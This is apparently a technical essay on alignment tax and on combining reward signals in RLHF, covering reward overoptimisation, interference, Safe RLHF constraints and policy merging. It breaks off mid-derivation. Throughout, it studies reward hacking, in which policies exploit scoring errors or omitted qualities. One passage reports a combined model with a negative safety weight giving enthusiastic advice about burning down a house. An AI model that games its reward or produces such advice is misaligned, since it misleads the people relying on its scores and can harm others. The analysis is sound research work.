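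I wouldn't use the theorem to predict the size of an alignment tax in a language model. It assumes that the optimiser continues until it can't improve the signal any further, whereas developers stop training before then or use a KL penalty. Clarity also can't fall without limit. A model that has only learned to imitate text may be far from its best possible performance, in which case accuracy and clarity can both improve for a while.

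Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold every attribute the reward omits at its current value, so that increasing a suitably chosen reward brings a real improvement. This is hard because the omitted attributes are often the ones nobody thought to list. A KL penalty is a crude version of this remedy, since it limits the total change in the policy without distinguishing between qualities. The second is to revise the reward regularly so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most.

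### Paying for part of the job

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply an older result from economics. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees whose pay depends on only some of their tasks move effort towards those tasks and away from the rest. In Wang and Huang's version, a model divides a fixed budget of effort among $N$ qualities, with diminishing returns for each. The evaluation covers only $K$ of them. They write the weight that determines effort on quality $i$ as

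$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is how much the quality really matters, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives the model's behaviour. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the strength setting of Zhu and colleagues.) They prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than in the ideal allocation, and that the overall value of the output is lower than the ideal.

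Suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally, with $w = 1$ for both, but the reward covers only accuracy, with $r = 1$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the effective weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model spends 80% of its effort on accuracy and 20% on clarity, instead of half on each. Clarity ends up 37% below its ideal level, but the sum of the two qualities is only 5% lower because accuracy is 26% above its ideal level.

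Wang and Huang call such distortion inevitable, but their result doesn't show that every incomplete reward brings an alignment tax. They compare the trained model with an ideal one, while the tax is measured against the model before training. A model could fall short of the ideal for clarity and still be clearer than it was before training.

They also argue that a judge who gives a single overall score covers very little, because the score is only one dimension of feedback. I don't think this follows. If the score weighted every quality by its true importance, then $r_i = w_i$ for every $i$, and their own formula would give the ideal allocation. A weighted sum of several signals is also a single number, so splitting one score into five helps only if it changes how much each quality affects the total.

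Covering every quality may get harder as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool and every pair adds one quality, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 20 tools give 210. Wang and Huang show that coverage falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. However, running the tests on a finished program can check many interactions at once, which may take less work than checking each quality separately.

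### Errors in the reward

A reward can cover the right quality and still score some answers wrongly. Training towards high scores then favours answers that the reward overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on this effect. Measuring it with human judgments would have required a huge number of them, so the OpenAI team replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model's score, called the *gold reward*, stood for what people really want. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher.

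Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each smaller model provided a *proxy reward*, the imperfect score that training actually uses. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward along the way. It rose at first, then fell, even as the proxy reward went on climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fit the gold reward well:

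$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n curve, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ determines how quickly that rate falls. The gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

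Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$ and reached a higher peak gold reward. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiments included only these two policy sizes.

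Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy. It had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, but it still casts some doubt on the argument that the penalty protects quality by keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give very long answers high scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy is real, so the gold reward still rises,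 but more slowly than the proxy.

The three-answer example can show the same rise and fall, even with only one pair in the wrong order. Let the true quality of A, B and C be 0.3, 1 and 0.4. The reward correctly puts A last but wrongly puts C above B. Average quality starts at 0.53, rises to 0.56 with mild training ($\beta = 1$), and falls to 0.49 with stronger training ($\beta = 0.5$). As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives C every time and quality falls to 0.40.

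A falling gold reward is a failure on the target quality itself. Other qualities suffer because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. If it overrates length, for example, responses become less concise. The distinction between scoring errors and omitted qualities isn't sharp. Gao and colleagues point out that a proxy which ignores a relevant feature can also make the gold reward fall, and cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A more accurate reward model for the same quality can fix a scoring error, but it won't add a quality that none of the comparisons covered.

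Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the achievable improvement depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

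where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this ceiling, and only more data can.

In the experiments, the best gold reward did grow roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and nobody has yet tested the formula in actual training.

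All this suggests making the reward more accurate and optimising the policy less strongly against it. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, or average several scorers in the hope that their errors cancel.

### Interference inside the network

In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, the new probabilities for a prompt depend only on the rewards of answers to that prompt. Training on questions about company filings would therefore not require any change in how a model answers other questions. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one prompt can change its answers to others.

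This is the most likely cause of the 30-point loss on Yuan's routing task, which had no preference pairs of its own. But a lack of pairs doesn't predict the damage, since the extraction task also had none and was almost unharmed.

A theory of which abilities suffer comes from Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*. A network represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, $v$, and each capability to another. Alignment training shifts the representation by some vector $\delta$, whose length can't exceed a budget $B$. The gain in safety is how far $\delta$ goes in the safety direction, and the change in a capability is how far it goes in that capability's direction. The tax rate is

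$$\tau = \|P_C\, v\|^2$$

where $P_C\,v$ is the projection of the safety direction onto the subspace that the capability directions span. With a single capability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$.

When the safety and capability directions are 120° apart, the tax rate $\tau$ is 0.25. Moving straight along the safety direction gains $B$ in safety and loses $0.5B$ in capability. Keeping capability unchanged requires moving at right angles to the capability direction, which limits the safety gain to $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, or $0.87B$, 13% below the maximum. Accepting a capability loss of $0.25B$ raises the safety gain to $0.96B$, and gaining the last 4% means losing another $0.25B$ in capability.

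An angle of 60° also gives a tax rate of 0.25, because squaring removes the sign, but at 60° moving along the safety direction *raises* capability by $0.5B$. The tax rate measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, and is the same whether capability falls or rises. By Young's equations, safety and capability would rise together at an angle of zero, and the hardest case is 180°. Young instead describes zero as the hardest case, where every safety gain reduces capability.

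Young divides the overlap into two parts, one from the tasks themselves and one from fitting many features into limited space. Persuasive and manipulative writing may overlap because they use the same skills, and a larger model wouldn't change that. The second, accidental part should shrink as the representation gets more dimensions. If 100 unrelated capabilities have random directions, they add about 0.1 to the tax rate in a space of 1,000 dimensions and about 0.01 in a space of 10,000.

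The theory also covers two safety goals at once, which is closer to the situation in a hybrid objective. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the goals, and $a$ and $b$ the cosines of their angles with a capability. If training must leave the capability unchanged, the cosine between what remains of the two goals is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\rho - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

Young concludes that protecting a capability makes two goals easier to combine if one goal raises that capability and the other lowers it. For example, when $\rho = 0$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, protecting the capability raises the cosine between the goals from 0 to 1/3 and the largest equal gain on both from 0.71 to 0.82.

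That improvement appears only because Young measures each gain as a fraction of the largest gain still possible, and protecting the capability lowers that maximum from $B$ to $0.87B$. In absolute terms, the largest equal gain is $0.71B$ with or without the protection. It couldn't have gone up, since adding a constraint never makes a new outcome achievable. The stated theorem also fails for some strongly opposed goals. With $\rho = -0.9$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.1$, protecting the capability lowers the cosine to −0.99. The first example still shows something useful, which is that the two goals' effects on the capability cancel, so a developer can protect it without giving up any equal progress on them.

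Young reports no experiments. One could test the theory by measuring the directions before training, predicting the change in each task, and then training the model. It would count against the theory if the tasks with the largest predicted losses didn't lose the most. The directions can't be the whole explanation, because Yuan's eight runs started from the same model, and therefore from the same angles, yet routing accuracy fell by 17 to 45 points.

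There is also evidence against the assumption that safety has its own direction. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the models on 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, and removed those directions from the update. If the directions had been specific to safety, this might have removed the harmful behaviour and kept the maths ability, but both declined together. Removing the alignment directions hurt maths more than removing random ones did, without reducing harmfulness any further. The linear picture could still hold if safety overlaps with nearly everything, but it would then be much less useful for predicting which tasks will suffer.

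Even a right angle may not last as training continues. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe. It argues that the first updates can be at right angles to the directions that safety depends on, while the curvature of the training loss bends later updates towards them. Under its assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time could multiply the damage by 16. Young's theory treats the directions as fixed and holds only near the starting model.

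*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports interference between two abilities whose training gradients were nearly at right angles. This doesn't directly refute Young, whose angles are between directions in the representation rather than between weight updates, but it suggests that a right angle gives only weak protection against interference. I think Yuan's routing result is good evidence that interference happens, but nobody has shown that Young's angles can predict it.

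### Matching remedies to causes

A developer can often narrow down the cause by checking where the loss appears. If answers to the training prompts get higher rewards but become less clear, the reward probably omits clarity, and the natural remedy is to add a signal for it. If the reward rises while a more careful evaluation of the rewarded quality falls, the reward has errors. Averaging several scorers can reduce these errors if the scorers make different mistakes. When noise and gold reward have equal variance, averaging four scorers with independent noise raises the share of any reward gain that is real from half to 80%.

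If training worsens abilities that its prompts never called on, the likely cause is interference, and the remedy is to protect those abilities. InstructGPT's developers did this by mixing pretraining text into the training data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead removes the part of each update that would disturb existing abilities, using an approximation that is accurate only for small changes.

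A remedy that doesn't match the cause may not help. Ten reward models that all leave out clarity can give identical rewards to A, B and C, and training on their average at $\beta = 1$ still lowers clarity from 0.78 to 0.52. Adding a clarity signal would fix that, but it would not train Yuan's model to keep choosing the right routing label unless the training prompts also included routing requests.

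## In what ways can several signals be combined?

Once a developer adds a clarity signal, every answer has two scores. GRPO needs a single reward for each answer and DPO needs a single winner for each pair, so the developer has to choose how to merge the scores and at what stage. These choices affect which answers the model learns to give, even if every score is accurate.

### Rules for merging scores

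Suppose a user asks how to take two medicines together. Answer P gives full instructions but leaves out the dangers, Q is close to a refusal, and R gives general guidance with a warning. One signal scores helpfulness and another scores safety, both from 0 to 1.

| | P | Q | R | Top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.50 | P |
| Safety | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Q |
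| Weighted sum, half each | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.500 | P |
| Product | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.250 | R |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | R |
| Helpfulness, if safety is at least 0.4 | rejected | 0.15 | 0.50 | R |

P has the highest weighted sum because a very high score on one quality can make up for a very low score on another. A product allows much less of this, since a score near zero pulls the whole product towards zero. The minimum allows none, but it also doesn't rise when the better score improves, so an answer with 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.90 for safety would only tie with R.

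A threshold is the natural choice for a requirement such as a valid format, but it discards information. An answer that fails with a safety score of 0.39 is treated the same as one that scores zero, so training can't favour the near miss. A GRPO group in which every answer fails provides no training signal. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) also lists a strict priority order, where a lower-ranked signal only breaks ties. Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so in practice the lower-ranked signal has almost no effect.

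Developers can also mix these rules. *Self-OPD* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) trains an image generator on a weighted sum of several scores but vetoes any candidate that scores well below the model's default image on any one of them.

The units matter too. If safety scores ran from 0 to 10, equal weights would make safety count ten times as much, and R's lowest score would always be helpfulness. A product gives the same ranking in either unit, but it needs scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry rewards don't have.

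### What a weighted sum can reach

P, Q and R are all on the Pareto front because none of them beats another on both scores, but no choice of weights gives R the highest total. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the totals are $0.15 + 0.80w$ for P, $0.90 - 0.75w$ for Q and 0.50 for R. P beats R when $w$ is above 0.44, and Q beats R when $w$ is below 0.53, so at least one of them beats R at every weight.

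On a graph of helpfulness against safety, R lies below the straight line from P to Q. A weighted sum never picks a point below a line joining two other options, so no $w$ picks R. If R scored 0.56 on both qualities, it would lie above the line, and any $w$ from 0.46 to 0.51 would pick it.

But a policy can vary its answers. One that gives P 44% of the time and Q 56% of the time averages 0.502 for helpfulness and 0.57 for safety. This beats R on both, so R isn't on the Pareto front of average scores, which is why weighted sums miss it. In general, a random mix of two policies is itself a policy, so the average scores that policies can achieve form a shape with no dents. Every point on the Pareto front of such a shape maximises some weighted sum, so weighted sums can reach the whole front as long as training can produce any probability distribution over answers.

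Whether this is a problem depends on whether only the average scores matter. Each user who asks about the medicines gets either dangerous instructions or a near-refusal, and many would prefer R. To favour R, the developer has to take the product or the minimum of each answer's scores before averaging across answers. The product of the mix's two average scores is 0.29, which is higher than R's 0.25, but the average of its products is only 0.14.

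Without a KL penalty, a weighted sum is also very sensitive to its weights. At $w = 0.484$, any mix of P and Q is equally good, but at any other weight the best policy gives only P or only Q. A KL penalty makes the switch between them gradual. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and $\beta = 0.2$, raising $w$ from 0.45 to 0.55 raises P's share from 31% to 45%.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the problem is no longer convex when an algorithm adjusts a network's weights instead of choosing a distribution directly. Training can then fail to reach a point on the Pareto front even when that point maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives.

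### Adding scores after a log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, looked for a rule for combining rewards that follows from a clear goal. They call an answer good on quality $i$ if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward on that quality and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's. They want a policy that produces the answers the original model would give, restricted to those that are good on every quality.

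By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies each answer's old probability by its chance of being good on everything. The KL-penalised solution multiplies the old probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward that training uses. At $\beta = 1$ the two match if $u$ is the logarithm of that chance. If judgements of the different qualities are independent for any given answer, the chances multiply and their logarithms add:

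$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

So adding the transformed rewards works like a logical AND. Suppose the scores of P, Q and R are probabilities of beating the reference answers. P's raw rewards are then 2.94 above the reference for helpfulness and 1.73 below it for safety, while R is level on both. At $\beta = 1$, training on the raw sum multiplies P's probability relative to R's by 3.4, while training on the transformed sum multiplies R's probability relative to P's by 1.8.

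The transform is nearly a straight line far below the reference and flattens out above it, so answers that are already good gain little from getting better. If one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%, training on the raw reward multiplies the better one's relative probability by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. This also helps with a single reward, because a reward model probably can't tell two such good answers apart reliably.

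The choice of reference answers partly replaces weights, since a reference that is harder to beat leaves more answers on the steep part of the curve. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. A canned refusal would be far too easy to beat on helpfulness, so there they used the reward that only the top 15% of answers exceed, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt.

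The independence assumption is harder to check, because separate reward models contain no information about how the judgements overlap. The formula gives R a 25% chance of being good on both qualities, but the true chance is 50% if the same half of labellers approves of it on both, and zero if one half approves of its helpfulness and the other half approves of its safety. For P the true chance must be between 10% and 15%, so R could be the best or the worst choice by this standard.

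### Holding one signal above a level

A weight sets how much of one score can be traded for another, and few developers know how many points of helpfulness they should give up for a point of safety. It may be easier to set a minimum level of safety and maximise helpfulness subject to that. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a training method.

In Safe RLHF, labellers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $r$. The harmlessness rankings train a *cost model* $c$, which gives more harmful answers higher numbers. The safe and unsafe labels fix its zero point, so a positive cost means that the answer is probably unsafe. This makes a limit on the cost meaningful, which it would not be for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, whose zero point is arbitrary.

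Ideally no answer would have a positive cost, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer. Dai and colleagues instead limit the average cost, with a constant $d$ that sets how strict the limit is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a *multiplier* $\mu$, which is a weight on the cost that changes during training. The policy trains on $r - \mu c$. If the average cost is above the limit, $\mu$ rises, and if it is below, $\mu$ falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, uses the update

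$$\ln \mu_{k+1} = \ln \mu_k + \alpha\, \mu_k \big(\mathbb{E}[c] + d\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $k$ counts the updates. Working with the logarithm keeps $\mu$ positive.

For the medicine question, suppose the developer wants an average safety score of at least 0.5, with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.2$. When $\mu = 0$, training considers only helpfulness, P gets 89% of the probability and average safety is about 0.20. Because this is below the limit, the multiplier rises until average safety reaches 0.5, at $\mu = 1.03$. The policy then gives P 40% of the probability, Q 35% and R 25%, so it meets the limit even though 40% of its answers still leave out the dangers.

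A weighted sum with a fixed weight of 1.03 on safety would give the same policy. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives this for any number of constraints. It also implies that raising the multiplier on a single constrained score raises that score's average at a rate equal to its variance divided by $\beta$. The average never falls as the multiplier rises, so a simple search finds the right multiplier. The paper's own experiment reverses the roles, maximising safety while keeping helpfulness above a minimum.

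In the ideal case, then, a constraint is a way of finding a weight. Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 and found that none did as well. In theory, a fixed weight close to the final multiplier should have done about as well. Perhaps none of the seven was close enough, or perhaps adjusting the weight during training helps when a run never reaches the exact solution.

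The moving weight also has drawbacks. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, because the policy and the multiplier have to change together. Even in the simplified problem where training chooses a distribution directly, the basic guarantee that Moskovitz and colleagues describe applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. Developers normally release the last policy instead. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap with a different update.

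*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. Greater confidence about an average would still not rule out the policy that gives P 40% of the time, so a developer who cares about the worst answers needs a limit on how often they occur.

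Moskovitz and colleagues instead use constraints to stop training from pushing any reward too far. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the words matched a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate set of measures showed that training on either reward led to overoptimisation, and they call the point where this begins the reward's *proxy point*. The best combination of values for the two rewards differed from the proxy points found separately, because the rewards are correlated.

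One objective keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each reward to reach at least its proxy point. The multiplier on a reward can fall to zero once the reward reaches that point, but the reward may still drift upwards as the other one improves. Another version requires each reward to equal its proxy point, so its multiplier can become negative and push the reward back down. Finding the proxy points takes either several training runs or a search within one run, and both methods need regular checks against a measure the developer trusts.

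### Merging before or during training

The earliest place to merge signals is the preference data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides preparing this data into generating answers, evaluating them and turning the evaluations into a form that training can use. A developer who has scored answers on several qualities can merge each answer's scores, then build pairs for DPO from the combined scores. With the product rule, R would win against both P and Q.

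Another option is to build separate helpfulness pairs and safety pairs and train on them together. This works badly for the medicine question. P beats R on helpfulness but loses on safety, and the other two pairs conflict in the same way. With equal numbers of both kinds, all three answers get equal fitted rewards. The data would not show that R is acceptable on both qualities while P and Q each fail badly on one. Keeping only pairs where one answer wins on both qualities would avoid the contradictions, but it would leave no pairs here.

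Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) avoids this by keeping the size of one score. Let $r_1$ be helpfulness and $r_2$ safety, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. In DPO the policy's log-ratio $h$ stands in for the reward, so the aim is $\beta h = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, up to a constant that cancels. Solving for $r_2$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss for the safety comparisons gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_2}\big(\beta\,\Delta h - w_1\,\Delta r_1\big)\Big)\Big]$$

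where $\Delta$ means the chosen answer's value minus the rejected one's. If the safer answer is much less helpful, $\Delta r_1$ is strongly negative, the loss is already low, and training pushes less hard towards that answer. The helpfulness scores can come from a reward model or, as Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, describe, from a policy that DPO has already trained for helpfulness.

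With PPO or GRPO, it is simplest to combine the signals in the reward. Any of the rules in the table works, because all the scores for an answer are available at once.

A developer can also compute an advantage for each signal and add the advantages. For a weighted sum, subtracting the group mean gives the same result whether it is done before or after adding. The order does matter when dividing by the standard deviation, because normalising each signal separately gives them all the same spread, while normalising only the total lets the signal with the largest spread dominate.

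Zhang and colleagues argue that merging scores avoids the conflicts that arise when each objective has its own loss. Their method trains an image model to imitate its own best-scoring attempts, so a step that scores well overall can serve as a single target. In ordinary policy-gradient training with a weighted sum of rewards, merging doesn't by itself remove conflicts between them, because the gradient of the total reward equals the weighted sum of the separate gradients.

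### Merging models that are already trained

Developers can also train a separate policy for each signal and combine the policies afterwards. The KL-penalised objective makes this possible. Its solution for a single reward $r_i$ can be rearranged as $e^{r_i/\beta} = Z_i\, \pi_i / \pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\pi_i$ is the best policy for that reward and $Z_i$ is its normalising constant. The best policy for the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \prod_i (e^{r_i/\beta})^{w_i}$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

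$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 - \sum_i w_i} \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\,w_i}$$

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows that when the weights add up to one, the reference model drops out of the formula and a weighted sum of rewards becomes a weighted product of policies.

The medicine answers show how a product of policies differs from a random choice between them, again with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.2$.

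| Policy | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Trained on safety only | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Equal-weight product of the two | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Random choice between the two | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Training on the equal-weight sum would give the same probabilities as the product. R is much more likely under the product than under the random choice because neither policy gives it a very low probability.

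Shi and colleagues apply the formula as the answer is generated. At each step, they raise each model's next-token probabilities to the power of that model's weight and multiply the results. This is an approximation because the formula holds for whole answers, and they acknowledge that working token by token may lower quality. The models can differ in size, but they must divide text into the same tokens, and all of them must run for every token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also sets the trade-off while the model is in use, but it adjusts the output of one frozen model.

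All of this requires something like the KL penalty. Without it, the helpfulness policy would always give P and the safety policy would always give Q. R would have zero probability in both, so nobody could tell from the two policies whether R was a good compromise or useless. Shi and colleagues prove that, without a suitable penalty, any method that sees only the reference model and the single-signal policies can fail badly in this way.

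*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) averages the networks' weights instead of their outputs. It trains several copies of the same model, each on a different reward, and then takes $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ are the weights of copy $i$ and the shares $\lambda_i$ add up to one. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the copies.

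There is no obvious reason why averaging the weights of two networks should work. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses: that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the same average of the original models' scores, and that varying each model's share in the average traces out the whole Pareto front. They prove that both hold approximately in a simplified case that is reasonable when training changes the weights only slightly. In tests on news summaries, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy, the averaged models produced a front of much the same shape as models retrained for each weighting of the rewards.

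Shi and colleagues show that averaging weights can fail. An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, multiplies two sets of weights together. Reversing the sign of both sets doesn't change the output, but averaging the reversed weights with the originals gives zero. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore have a useless average. The example shows that the method has no general guarantee, though such a case is unlikely when models are fine-tuned from a shared starting point. If training changes only a final linear layer, averaging the weights is the same as multiplying the token probabilities.

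### What each choice costs and who sets the weights

Shi and colleagues tried eleven weightings of two signals, from all of one to all of the other in steps of 0.1. The compute needed to cover that range depends on where the signals are merged.

| Where the signals merge | Models to train | Models to run at use | When someone sets the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs, reward or advantages | 11 | 1 | Before training |
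| Network weights | 2 | 1 | After training |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 2 | At each use |
| Weights written into the prompt | 1 | 1 | At each use |

The method in the last row trains one model on prompts that include the desired weights. It takes the least compute, but it depends on the model responding sensibly to combinations of weights it has rarely or never seen in training. For a company that wants one model with one fixed trade-off, merging the signals in the reward needs only one training run and avoids the approximations of combining models later.

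Separate signals also need separate labels, which Paunova puts at two to three times the cost of overall preference labels. The separate labels may be better, though. In Dai and colleagues' project, labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% of the time on a single overall preference.

When a developer merges the signals before training, its engineers set the trade-off, often without users knowing what it is. Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the trade-off after training is more transparent and lets different users have different models. With a constraint, the developer still decides but sets a level, which outsiders can check more easily than a weight.

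Users who can set the weights could make the combined model harmful. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained for better answers with one trained for safer answers, and gave the safer model a negative weight. At weights of 5 and −4, the combined model responded to a question about burning down a house with enthusiastic advice about fires. Neither model had been trained to be harmful, but the negative weight favored answers that the safer model gave low probability. A developer who offers adjustable weights would need to keep control of the safety weight.

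### When people disagree

Sometimes the signals conflict because the labellers disagree. Suppose 60% of labellers rank the medicine answers P, R, Q and the other 40% rank them Q, R, P. A reward model fitted to all their comparisons ranks P first, so training favours an answer that 40% of labellers rank last. With a separate reward for each group, the developer could instead score each answer by the lower of its two rewards, which would favour R if both groups found it tolerable.

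Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, offers standards for judging such methods. One of the least demanding is Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers A to B, A should get the higher reward. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear reward model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, can violate this standard even after training has minimised its loss perfectly.

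*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one voter, who scores answers as half of feature one plus all of feature two. Answer $a$ has features (1, 0), $b$ has (0, 0) and $c$ has (−0.01, 0.01), so the voter slightly prefers $c$ to $b$. Suppose a reward model is fitted to these preferences and its weights have a fixed total size. Both comparisons with $a$ depend almost entirely on feature one, and clearly separating $a$ from the other two answers lowers the loss far more than ranking $b$ and $c$ correctly. The model therefore puts nearly all its weight on feature one and ranks $b$ above $c$. With several voters, the total size need not be fixed, because their disagreements penalise large weights in much the same way.

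Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so their results also apply to merging qualities. They prove that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks, can still violate Pareto optimality. Each comparison can be represented as a vector, the difference between the two answers' features. Under certain assumptions, linear models satisfy Pareto optimality if these vectors are equally long and spread evenly in all directions. Real preference data are far from meeting this condition, but a developer could bring them closer by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

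The proofs show that violations can happen, but not how often they happen in large reward models. They are still a reason to fit a separate reward model to each signal and combine the scores afterward. If each model ranks answers correctly on its own quality, an answer that is better on every quality will have a higher total under any positive weights.

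## Does averaging several judges of the same quality help?

A developer can also use several signals for a single quality. For example, five judges might all score helpfulness, and the developer would train the model on their average score. Such a group, called an *ensemble*, is meant to reduce the scoring errors behind the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues found. How well this works depends mostly on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

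### How averaging shrinks errors

Suppose that $J$ judges score an answer, and that each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero across answers, each has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error $\bar e$ is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $J^2$. There are $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, so

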